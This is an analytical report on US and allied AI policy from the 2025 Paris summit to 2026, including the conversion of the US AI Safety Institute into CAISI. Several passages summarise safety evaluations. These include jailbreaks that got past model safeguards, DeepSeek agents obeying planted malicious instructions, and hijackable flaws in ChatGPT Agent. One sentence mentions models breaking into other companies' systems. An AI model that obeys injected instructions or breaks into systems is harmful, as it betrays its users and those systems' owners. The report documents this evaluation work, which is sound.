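In this passage, Vance said that people had advanced social agendas "through AI". He did not say that they had done so through safety work, though many people took the passage as an attack on AI safety. The connection to safety comes partly from his mention of safety regulations in the previous sentence, and partly from Biden's broad use of the word "safety", which covered bias. A listener could reasonably conclude that Vance wanted to remove bias work from AI policy. The Gemini example is not a reason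 to stop testing whether models can help people make biological weapons, and Vance did not claim that it was.

He also said nothing about bias in the sense of unequal treatment. Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025) quotes a statement by Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the American advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, that raised the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans and government services.

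### European rules and small firms

Vance criticised two European laws by name. He objected to the rules in the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, on taking down content and policing "so-called misinformation". He accepted that the internet should be safe, but said that stopping a predator from preying on a child was different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion. He also said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, meant endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines for smaller firms, and that some had blocked European users as a result.

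Neither law deals mainly with AI. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, had taken effect in August 2024, and Nextgov presented the speech as a sign of how far American policy would differ from it. Vance never mentioned the act. He argued by analogy that because Europe had regulated platforms and data badly, it was likely to regulate AI badly too.

His point about the GDPR again concerns fixed costs and is plausible, though he gave no figures. But the lack of a single national law can also hurt small firms. At the Senate hearing, Reed repeatedly asked for a comprehensive federal privacy law. By one senator's count, 19 American states had already passed their own laws, and Reed said that a business in Kansas might have to ask customers where they lived before it knew how to treat their data. He said multinational companies could handle this much more easily. Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas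 cited an estimate that compliance could cost businesses up to $239 billion a year if Congress did not act. Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla, which advertises the privacy of its Firefox browser, argued that American companies were at a disadvantage because at least 140 countries had national privacy laws and the United States did not.

Vance had been open to such a law at the time. He asked Reed which states had handled data privacy well, so that Congress could learn from them before writing national rules. In Paris he treated European privacy law only as a burden.

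His complaint about the Digital Services Act had less to do with small firms. He said the act affected many of America's most productive technology companies, and he warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American companies with international operations. These are largely the same incumbents whose requests for safety rules he told his audience to distrust a few minutes later. One can consistently oppose both European regulation and regulatory capture by big companies. But Vance had proposed asking who benefits from a policy, and the largest companies in the market would be among those who benefit from his position on the Digital Services Act.

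### AI and work

Vance predicted that AI "will never replace human beings." He thought too many leaders of the AI industry missed the point when they talked about replacing workers. He later made the more modest claim that almost all of the most immediate uses of AI, in fields such as law, medicine and manufacturing, would supplement people's work. He expected productivity to rise and workers to share the gains through higher wages and better benefits.

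Vance cited no study for either version. He could have used an example that Reed had given the senators. A small construction company spends many evenings preparing one bid for a contract. With AI it can prepare ten, perhaps win two, and hire three more people. This works well for the first company to try it, but if every builder in town submits ten bids, there are still no more contracts, and one company's extra work comes at another's expense.

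A tool can help each worker and still reduce the number of workers. Suppose ten clerks each process ten insurance claims a day. If AI lets each process 12.5, eight clerks can do the work of ten. All ten keep their jobs only if the number of claims rises from 100 to 125 a day, or if the employer finds them other work. In some industries, lower costs may well create that much new demand. Vance's conclusion depends on this happening widely, and he did not argue that it would. His use of "never" is harder still to defend, because evidence about how AI is used today cannot show that no later system will be able to do more.

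Most of the policies Vance offered were meant to prepare workers for AI, and he announced none for people who still lose their jobs to it. He said schools would teach students to manage and supervise AI tools, and he promised the country the best-trained workforce in the world. Together with a "worker first" immigration policy, he said, this would attract businesses that had moved jobs abroad. He also guaranteed American workers a say in all major policy decisions.

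### The "hand-wringing" sentence

The best-known line of the speech, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", comes about seven minutes in, near the middle of a passage on energy and industry. Vance had just said that the AI industry needed reliable power and high-quality semiconductors, yet too many friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. He said the AI future would be won by building, from power plants to factories for the chips of the future. He then spoke for about a minute about the physical economy, the people who work with their hands, and the energy that AI would need.

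The report on Value The Markets ends the quotation at the word "building", leaving out the power plants and factories Vance went on to mention. The shortened line could be read as telling developers to press ahead with building AI models without safety work. In context, Vance was telling governments, above all European ones, to spend less time worrying and more time on infrastructure.

Even in context, the line is not harmless. "Hand-wringing" means anxious, useless fuss, and Vance did not say which safety concerns he thought useless. He used the word "safety" five times in the speech without defining it, so the line could apply to any of the meanings Biden's officials had given the word.

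Vance also drew a false contrast between safety and building. Biden had pursued both safety tests and faster construction of data centres, and testing a model for dangerous capabilities does not delay a power plant. Governments have to set priorities because money and officials' attention are limited, but Vance did not show that safety work had held up any factory or power station.

### The dangers Vance named and left out

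Vance did talk about dangers, and at some length. He spent about a minute and a half on the threat from hostile governments alone.

| Danger | What Vance said about it |
|---|---|
| Censorship and political slant in AI products | The administration would keep American systems free of both |
| Theft and misuse of American AI and chip technology | The administration would guard against both, together with allies |
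| Use of AI by authoritarian governments for military power, spying, censorship and propaganda | The administration would block it, "full stop" |
| Dependence on cheap technology from authoritarian states | Countries that accepted it were chaining themselves to a master |
| Loss of jobs | AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them |
| Predators who target children | A real danger of the internet; he did not connect it with AI, as he had in 2024 |
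| Discrimination in hiring, lending or policing | Nothing |
| Biological and chemical weapons made with the help of AI | Nothing |
| Cyberattacks carried out with AI | Nothing directly; he warned that authoritarian suppliers seek to infiltrate information infrastructure |
| Loss of human control over AI | Nothing |

Vance came closest to discussing AI safety, as researchers understand it, when he spoke about hostile governments. He said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. A separate transcript, Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, has the same wording. Vance promised to close off adversaries' paths to AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He did not name China, but his examples of cheap exported technology were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. According to Mullins, China's vice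 premier, Zhang Guoqing, was in the audience.

These promises concern what officials would soon prefer to call AI security. They overlap with older concerns about misuse, because a stolen model could help a hostile state plan a cyberattack or develop a weapon. But keeping a model from adversaries does not stop a terrorist from using it through an ordinary subscription. To guard against that, developers have to find out what the model can do and build safeguards into it, and Vance did not discuss either task.

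He ended with a story that fits this view of danger. The day before, he had held a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right ones. The comparison fits theft and misuse, where the danger depends on who has the technology, but not loss of control, because a sword can't act on its own.

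In the last half-minute, Vance conceded that his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", "but focus matters", he said, and the focus now had to be on opportunity. He was ranking safety below opportunity rather than rejecting it. He did not say which concerns would remain, which agency would deal with them or what it could require of companies.

Officials could have quoted this concession and the promise to prevent misuse to defend testing models for dangerous capabilities, or the line about hand-wringing to argue for closing the testing programme. Vance did not mention the AI Safety Institute or testing, and he announced no decision about the voluntary pledges that companies had made to Biden. A reader of the speech alone could fairly conclude that the administration opposed heavy new regulation and had made safety a lower priority. Whether it would also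 stop the government's existing safety work depended on the reviews that Trump had ordered in January, which were still under way.

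## The Paris declaration and the response of allied governments

The French organisers had moved the summit away from safety well before Vance spoke. Emmanuel Macron had decided to hold it more than a year earlier, after the Bletchley Park summit. His special envoy for the event, Anne Bouverot, explained its aims to French deputies on 5 February 2025, six days before the speech. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde, ouverte à la presse, sur le sommet de Paris* (2025), she wanted to make the subject more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She also described a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI.

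### From safety to action and investment

The summit had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025) notes that this scope was broader than that of the two earlier summits. Safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley, now came mainly under trust in AI.

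A deputy from the far-right Rassemblement National asked Bouverot about the title of a session on "efficient and inclusive" governance. He found it interesting that French officials were using the word "efficient" so soon after Trump had created a department of government efficiency for Elon Musk. Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the titles well over two weeks earlier, and not for political reasons.

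In Seoul, leading AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the French summit. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the summit's programme included no follow-up on that promise.

Much of the attention went to investment. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), delivered on the evening of 10 February, the French president announced €109 billion of private investment in France, much of it for data centres. He promoted the country's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's "drill, baby, drill". He said that Europe was too slow most of the time, and that it had to simplify its rules and "synchronize with the rest of the world". He was referring mostly to permits, clinical trials and other approvals, and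 he left "smart regulation" of AI for the leaders to discuss the next day. Even so, he had complained about red tape some hours before Vance did.

### What the governments signed

The closing statement is titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. Press counts vary slightly, and some reports count all 60 signatories as countries. China and India signed, as did all 27 EU members and close American allies such as Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada.

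The signatories set six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- using AI in ways that are good for workers and labour markets;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

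The signatories announced a platform for public-interest AI and an observatory with the International Energy Agency to track AI's energy use. They also reaffirmed plans for a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, both of which came from a compact the UN General Assembly had adopted.

The declaration covers safety in one short paragraph. In it, the governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity". The word "risks" occurs nowhere else in the text, and the declaration omits the severe risks that ministers had described in Seoul nine months earlier.

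An early draft of the declaration, seen by the regulatory news service MLex, would have committed the governments to "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments. The final version only notes those commitments, and it omits the work of the international network of safety institutes.

Vance's speech cannot explain the weakening, because the text was finished before he gave it. Transformer's *Leaked* describes a draft of 30 January that already barely mentioned risks. The European Commission sent the final version to member states on 4 February, and all of them had voted to endorse it by the evening of 6 February, as the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records. American negotiators may still have contributed to the weakening, because the last weeks of drafting overlapped with the first weeks of Trump's presidency. The Commission had shown drafts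 to member states on 14, 21 and 31 January.

### Why Washington stayed out

The United States gave no official reason for not signing. Reuters reported that day that the US had not immediately explained its decision, and the Law Gazette later wrote that the government had declined to explain it. Many reports quoted Vance instead. His remarks are a fair guide to the administration's views, but he was arguing against European regulation, and the declaration would not have imposed any regulation.

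The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, gives the most specific account in *The Paris Summit*, which reports that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the United Nations. The signed text mentions the environment and the UN but not existential risk. If the account is right, the Americans may have got their way on the one point that concerned AI safety and still refused to sign because of the other two.

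This administration would have found other phrases hard to accept too. British press reports mentioned American unease at the words "sustainable and inclusive". The signatories also called for reflection on gender equality, three weeks after Trump had ordered that AI be free of "engineered social agendas". The one risk they promised to address was to information integrity, and Vance dismissed a similar concern in his speech as "so-called misinformation".

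Semafor's headline *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) is misleading because the declaration contained very little about AI safety. In refusing to sign, the two governments rejected multilateral governance and the social and environmental aims that came with it.

### Why London stayed out

Britain's stated objection was nearly the opposite. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it and too little on the "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) has the fullest account of Downing Street's comments that day, including the denial "This isn't about the US." Ministers were still giving this explanation in July, when Twycross (2025), a culture minister, repeated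 both reasons in almost the same words in a letter to a Conservative peer and noted that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

The complaint about national security is accurate. The word "security" does not appear in the declaration, and "secure" appears only in a list of adjectives about trustworthy AI. The British government had organised the Bletchley summit around misuse and loss of control, so it had reason to be disappointed.

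It is less clear that disappointment was a reason to refuse. Nothing in the text would have stopped Britain from doing more on security, and governments regularly sign communiqués they consider thin. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also reports that the trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the refusal because it kept open opportunities to work closely with American partners. Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium that week, and Britain was trying not to provoke him.

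France treated the two refusals differently. Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, told deputies in March that Britain had been heavily involved in the preparatory work and that France hoped to win it over, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Clara Chappaz* (2025). Britain's involvement fits a late decision not to sign better than a long-standing objection, though it does not show what prompted the decision.

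### The replies of Modi, Macron and von der Leyen

Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke just before Vance, so his address was not a reply, although some of it sounds like one. In the text from his office, he asked countries to work together on common rules for AI that would "address risks, and build trust". He began with bias, saying that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand will probably draw a right-handed person because right-handed people dominate the training data. He asked for data sets free from such bias and for measures against disinformation and deepfakes.

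Modi also agreed with Vance on several points. He said that governance was about promoting innovation as well as managing risks, and that technology changes work without making it disappear. His main concern, which Vance did not share, was poorer countries' access to computing power, talent and data.

Macron replied more directly, but Vance had already left the hall (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). "We need these rules for AI to move forward," Macron said in his closing speech. He argued that people would reject a technology they did not trust, so regulation would help AI to spread. In the same speech, he called for international governance and less red tape.

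Ursula von der Leyen took a similar position for the European Union. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (von der Leyen, 2025), she still called the meeting the third summit "on AI safety". She defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones, and said that safety was in the interest of business. She then conceded that "we have to cut red tape. And we will." She went on to announce a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, with €150 billion pledged by investors and industry and €50 billion to be added by the Union.

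The Europeans disagreed with Vance about whether rules help or hinder AI, but they mostly agreed with him that Europe had too many. This makes it hard to credit him with the changes that followed, because a government that loosened its rules after February 2025 might have been responding to Washington or carrying out its own plans. Even a decision made before the speech could have been a response to Trump's election three months earlier.

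### Britain renames its institute

On 14 February, three days after the summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the announcement.

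Ministers are unlikely to have designed a new name, a new team and a partnership with another department in the three days after Vance's speech. The timing does make the change look like a response to him, and the exclusion of bias and free speech closely matched his complaints. But if US politics influenced ministers, they were probably reacting to the new administration in general.

There are also two possible explanations within British policy itself. The Labour government had adopted a plan for AI-led growth on 13 January, a week before Trump took office. Britain had also long preferred the narrower meaning of safety, as the main focus of the Bletchley summit had shown. The institute had done some work on the wider effects of AI on society, but it was known mainly for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

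Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its later record on the most serious risks supports his claim. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as their developers intend. Such loss-of-control research is the part of AI safety furthest from ordinary national security. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and others. After the renaming, the institute reported its own funding as £66 million a year, and the government announced no cut.

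American influence is easier to see in Britain's delay of a planned AI law. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. On 24 February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. In her July letter, Twycross still wrote of an "ambition to bring forward AI legislation", which would have to fit "a broader global approach to AI security". The government's September 2026 summary of its AI policy listed no bill on frontier models.

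Worries about growth and a long dispute over AI and copyright also delayed the bill. Still, this is the clearest case of an ally adjusting its policy to Washington, because people in the governing party gave that as the reason for the delay.

### Brussels drops one law and delays another

The AI liability directive is the example people most often connect with the speech. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems win compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output.

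The Commission's 2025 work programme, adopted on 11 February, the day Vance spoke, listed the directive among 37 proposals to be withdrawn. The Commission said it foresaw no agreement among the lawmakers, and the proposal had by then been stuck for more than two years. Such a list takes more than an afternoon to prepare, so the Commission must have made the decision, in substance, before the speech.

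Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Financial Times that week that Europe itself wanted to reduce rules and was not responding to American pressure. She could be expected to say this even if it were untrue, but earlier events support her. In September 2024, two months before Trump's election, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of the burden of its digital rules. In January 2025 the Commission adopted a competitiveness plan based on his report.

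The code of practice for general-purpose models, which shows developers how to meet their duties under the AI Act, is a better test because Washington made a specific request about it. In April 2025, while experts were still drafting the code, the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object. The Commission published it anyway on 10 July, about two months after the legal deadline.

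The final code has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. Developers who sign this chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the code. An earlier draft also required every signatory to assess large-scale illegal discrimination, but the drafters moved it to an optional list in March 2025. Much like Britain, Europe kept the tests for weapons and loss of control but demoted the work on bias.

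The largest retreat was a 2026 law that delayed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets credit. The law moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the start moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, the National Law Review reported. The law also adds a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

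Three explanations compete here, and they do not exclude one another:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The rules were not ready to apply | The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late | Lateness justifies a short delay better than a general review of digital rules |
| European competitiveness | Draghi's report; in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause | Some of these companies had opposed parts of the act from the start |
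| American pressure | In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies | His main targets were digital taxes and the laws on platforms, which the delay left alone |

European demand alone would probably have produced some delay. France and Germany called for one in the days before the Commission made its proposal. American pressure made it harder to refuse, but nobody outside the negotiations can say by how much. The delay mostly affects protection against unfair or faulty decisions about individuals. The duties for developers of general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025.

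### France and India keep their course

France's position hardly changed, because it had been sceptical of strict rules for AI developers long before Vance was. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the large models that other products are built on. Mistral, the leading French developer, stood to benefit. When Chappaz promised in March 2025 to apply the act in a "balanced" way that favoured innovation, she added that the act's original philosophy was to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself, and that France had taken this position in the negotiations.

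France had not given up on testing either. On 31 January 2025, eleven days before the speech, it created a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, INESIA. Both the institute and the summit were French projects that Vance had no part in creating.

India, too, had preferred light regulation for years, so Modi could ask for global standards in Paris without intending to impose strict ones at home. India's technology ministry told parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. On 30 January 2025 the government announced an Indian AI safety institute, and it kept "safety" in the name after London and Washington had both dropped it. India's November 2025 guidelines on AI governance rely on existing laws and voluntary measures.

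### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. After "safety" at Bletchley and "action" in Paris, the hosts emphasized what AI could do for development, above all in poorer countries.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation. He was blunter about international rules than Vance, who had mostly attacked particular European laws and a cautious approach to AI. Kratsios objected to governments running AI policy together at all. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the summit on 20 February, arguing that bureaucracy and centralised control would keep people from benefiting from the technology.

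The United States nevertheless signed the summit's closing declaration the next day, along with China, the European Union and more than 80 others. The New Delhi declaration is not binding, and its measures, such as a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI, are voluntary, so a government can sign it and still reject any international body with power over its companies.

The Paris declaration was not binding either, so the lack of legal force cannot by itself explain why Washington refused to sign it but signed the Indian one. The content and the diplomacy more likely made the difference. The Indian hosts wrote about economic growth and access to AI, with less of the language on regulation and social aims that had put the Americans off in Paris. India also joined an American-led partnership on chip supply chains during the summit.

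Britain also signed the New Delhi declaration, which was no stronger on national security than the Paris one. Britain had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, saying that declaration was too weak on national security. Its decision in New Delhi makes it harder to believe that this was its only reason.

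## The remaking of the US AI Safety Institute

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute three days after the Paris summit and left most of the institute's work unchanged. The American institute kept its name four months longer but changed more. It has had three names since 2023. In 2026 it lost two directors within months, and White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

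### A small office without powers

After Harris announced the institute in London in November 2023, the Commerce Department set it up within NIST, its measurement and standards agency. Companies mostly adopt NIST's standards by choice, so the institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 spending law. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, became its first director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's research on making models act as their developers intend, became its head of AI safety.

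According to a White House fact sheet issued with Harris's speech, the institute would write guidelines for evaluating dangerous capabilities and run tests itself. It would also write technical guidance that regulators could use when making rules on algorithmic discrimination, transparency, privacy and watermarks for AI-generated content. A consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits would help, and it grew to more than 280 members, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

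In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. That November it published the results of a test it had run with its British counterpart on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two teams examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. In most cases the American team got around the safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

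A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The model solved 18 of 40 public cybersecurity exercises, while the best model the Americans compared it with solved 14. Neither test measured bias. Biden had given the institute a wide mission, but its best-known work already fitted the narrow meaning of safety.

### February to June 2025

Shortly before the Paris summit, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that the American delegation would include no staff from the institute. Officials had dropped an earlier plan to send people from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments. Since the French had moved the agenda away from safety, technical staff had less to do in Paris than they would have had at Bletchley. But the institute had hosted the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes in San Francisco less than three months earlier, and leaving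 it out of the delegation suggested that the new White House did not want it to represent the country.

Kelly announced her departure the same week. She had come from Biden's White House, and such officials usually leave when a new president takes office, so her exit alone is weak evidence of a change in policy.

The change to the consortium's terms in March is better evidence. Members contribute research under a written agreement with NIST, and on 14 March Wired reported that NIST had sent them a new version. NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of members, and it asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness. According to Wired, the new version also left out earlier language encouraging work on models that discriminate by sex, race, age or wealth, and on tools for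 labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin.

Much of the new wording came from Trump's order of 23 January, which suggests that someone had revised the agreement to match it. Unlike the speech, the revised agreement left out the words "AI safety". Officials also removed the work on fairness. But the agreement governed what outside partners offered to do. It did not cancel the institute's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic or require the institute's own staff to stop testing for weapons risks.

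On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators.

Little, if anything, in the institute's record fits this description. The institute could not regulate anyone, its agreements were voluntary, and its published model tests dealt with biology, hacking and software. Lutnick was probably thinking of Biden's AI policy as a whole. He also promised, in the next sentence, that AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards", and most of the tasks he then gave the centre concern national security.

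### The old mission and the new one

The table compares those tasks with the ones Biden's White House assigned to the institute in a November 2023 fact sheet and an October 2024 national security memorandum.

| Function | Under Biden | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main government contact for AI developers | Yes | Kept |
| Voluntary tests of companies' models | Yes | Kept, for capabilities that may threaten national security |
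| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Kept, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Autonomy of AI systems | In the 2024 memorandum | Not mentioned |
| Guidelines and best practices | On safety in general | Kept, for security |
| Discrimination, privacy and transparency | Yes | Gone |
| Watermarks and proof of where content comes from | Yes | Gone |
| Technical guidance for regulators | Yes | Gone; CAISI helps industry develop voluntary standards |
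| Work with other federal agencies on testing | Yes | Kept, with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence named |
| Work with foreign institutes | Sharing information and research | Replaced by resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation and seeking American dominance of standards |
| Comparing American and foreign AI | Not a stated task | Added |
| Hidden flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models | Not a stated task | Added |

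The work that survived was the closest to what safety researchers had wanted from the institute. Social harms disappeared almost entirely from its work, as one would expect from Vance's complaints in Paris.

The omission of autonomy matters more for AI safety. Officials who wanted CAISI to study loss of control could argue that the words "such as" before the list of risks left room for it. Sceptics could reply that the risks had to be "demonstrable" and that nobody had demonstrated loss of control, which was still largely a prediction in mid-2025.

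Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's response for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn away from public accountability and reducing long-term risks, towards innovation, speed and global competition. Carvao's reading fits nearly everything about the centre except its testing programme, which fits MacKenzie's. The centre's foreign work is also a partial exception, because its staff kept cooperating abroad regardless of the stated mission. NIST's news page lists a later joint exercise with the British institute and publications by the international network, which has also dropped "safety" from its name.

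### What CAISI published

The new task of comparing American and foreign AI produced the centre's best-known report. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. Staff ran the models on CAISI's own servers, so the results do not depend on how DeepSeek runs its app. For comparison they used OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks in all. CAISI found that:

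- the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model;
- GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance;
- agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on;
- with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models;
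- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The results on hijacked agents and jailbreaks are AI safety research by any earlier definition. A company that lets such an agent read its email needs to know whether a hostile message can take control of it. The 8 per cent figure does not mean that American models were secure in general, because it depends on the jailbreak that CAISI chose. A year earlier, the institute had got past an American model's safeguards in most of its attempts. R1-0528 is also an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards of such a model entirely, whichever country it comes from.

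Politics influenced the choice of subject more than the methods. Lutnick used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI, and the test for political slant covered only one government's narratives. But CAISI also tested American products, and in September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

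CAISI evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows a narrower gap between Chinese and American models than the first DeepSeek report might suggest. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI rated its overall ability on par with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability on par with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The publication of these findings is evidence that CAISI did not exist only to advertise American superiority.

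### Two directors and a halt in publication

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over CAISI in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

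In May the Commerce Department took down an announcement that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the June order on frontier models, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The same report revealed that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The order gave security agencies the leading role in a new testing scheme. CAISI continued to test models internally.

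The officials disagreed. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. Some of their colleagues resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any office could slow innovation. OpenAI pressed the administration to preserve CAISI's role.

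Vance's warning in Paris about large companies' motives also applies here. OpenAI may value CAISI's expertise, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer dealing with a civilian office with no power over release dates, rather than with security officials who might delay a model.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser (*CAISI Letter*, Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the centre for publicly comparing Chinese and American models and for exposing security weaknesses, and asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research where possible. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, but Budd had raised the matter by the end of June.

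The Associated Press slightly overstated the halt when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, a month after the Wall Street Journal reported the halt. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, or for this one after Budd's letter; the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Even so, the public lost a source of independent information about new American models in the same summer that some of them broke into other companies' systems.

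The third name came with a change in official terminology. On 29 September Trump signed an order that declared "a new era of Super Intelligence", as quoted in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies now had to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and in documents not required by statute. By the next afternoon, NIST had retitled its nine-year-old general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017).

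CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the same list of tasks as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few small changes to the names of NIST's offices. Unlike the previous renaming, this one did not change the center's tasks.

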